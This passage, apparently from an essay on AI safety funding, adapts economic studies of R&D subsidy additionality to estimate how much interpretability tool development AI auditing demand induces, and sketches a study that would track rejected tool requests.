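Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether research grants pay for projects that firms would have done anyway. Falk (2004), in *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies*, used a survey of applicants to an Austrian research fund to compare what firms expected to do without funding with what rejected applicants went on to do.

| Response to rejection | Expected by firms never rejected | Reported by rejected firms |
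|---|---|---|
| Carry out the project unchanged | 15% | 22% |
| Carry out a revised version | 57% | 47% |
| Cancel the project | 28% | 31% |

If the rejected firms are representative, funding would have affected 78% of projects, but only 31% would not have gone ahead without it. Among firms that carried out a revised version of their project, 43% started later and 61% took longer. Falk calls it "acceleration additionality" when support speeds a project up, as in the example of the commissioned method.

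The firms underestimated both how often projects would go ahead unchanged and how often firms would cancel them. Asking an audit team what would have happened without its request for a tool is therefore unlikely to give a reliable answer.

A safety funder or a company's tooling team could run a similar study by recording every tool that auditors request, including the requests it turns down. Researchers would later check whether anyone had built the rejected tools, when, and in what form. Rejected proposals may be weaker, which would make auditing look more influential than it is. Choosing by lottery among proposals of similar quality would deal with this problem. For tools that people eventually build either way, the result would be

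months brought forward = average completion date without support − average completion date with support

The study would have to count tools that never appear separately. It would also have to record which development teams use each finished tool and how much time or computing it saves them, because tool-building prompted by auditing doesn't advance capabilities unless someone uses the result to build models.

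Demand from auditing may also change what people build. OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* recommends that evaluations examine how funding affects the conduct and direction of research as well as its amount. If auditing led engineers to build a better verbaliser instead of a better method for choosing training data, it might even have made their work less valuable for improving capabilities.

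Such a study would need to run for several years. *The speed of the effects of publicly funded research on business* found that grants to research-intensive UK firms affected research spending in the following year, but took three years to change how the firms innovated. Finding no effect after one year would therefore prove little. But AI changes so quickly that the tool might be obsolete before the results arrived.

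The evidence on how much interpretability work auditing induces is still indirect. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire, which wants to use interpretability to control what models learn, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Commercial investors therefore seem willing to pay for general tools without an audit programme to commission them, which should reduce the share of the work that auditing induces. But Amodei, whose company built some of the most general tools in use, has argued that many of the risks of generative AI would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models. Safety and commercial demand therefore both encourage work on general tools, and funding totals can't show which of them a particular tool depended on, though records of rejected requests could.
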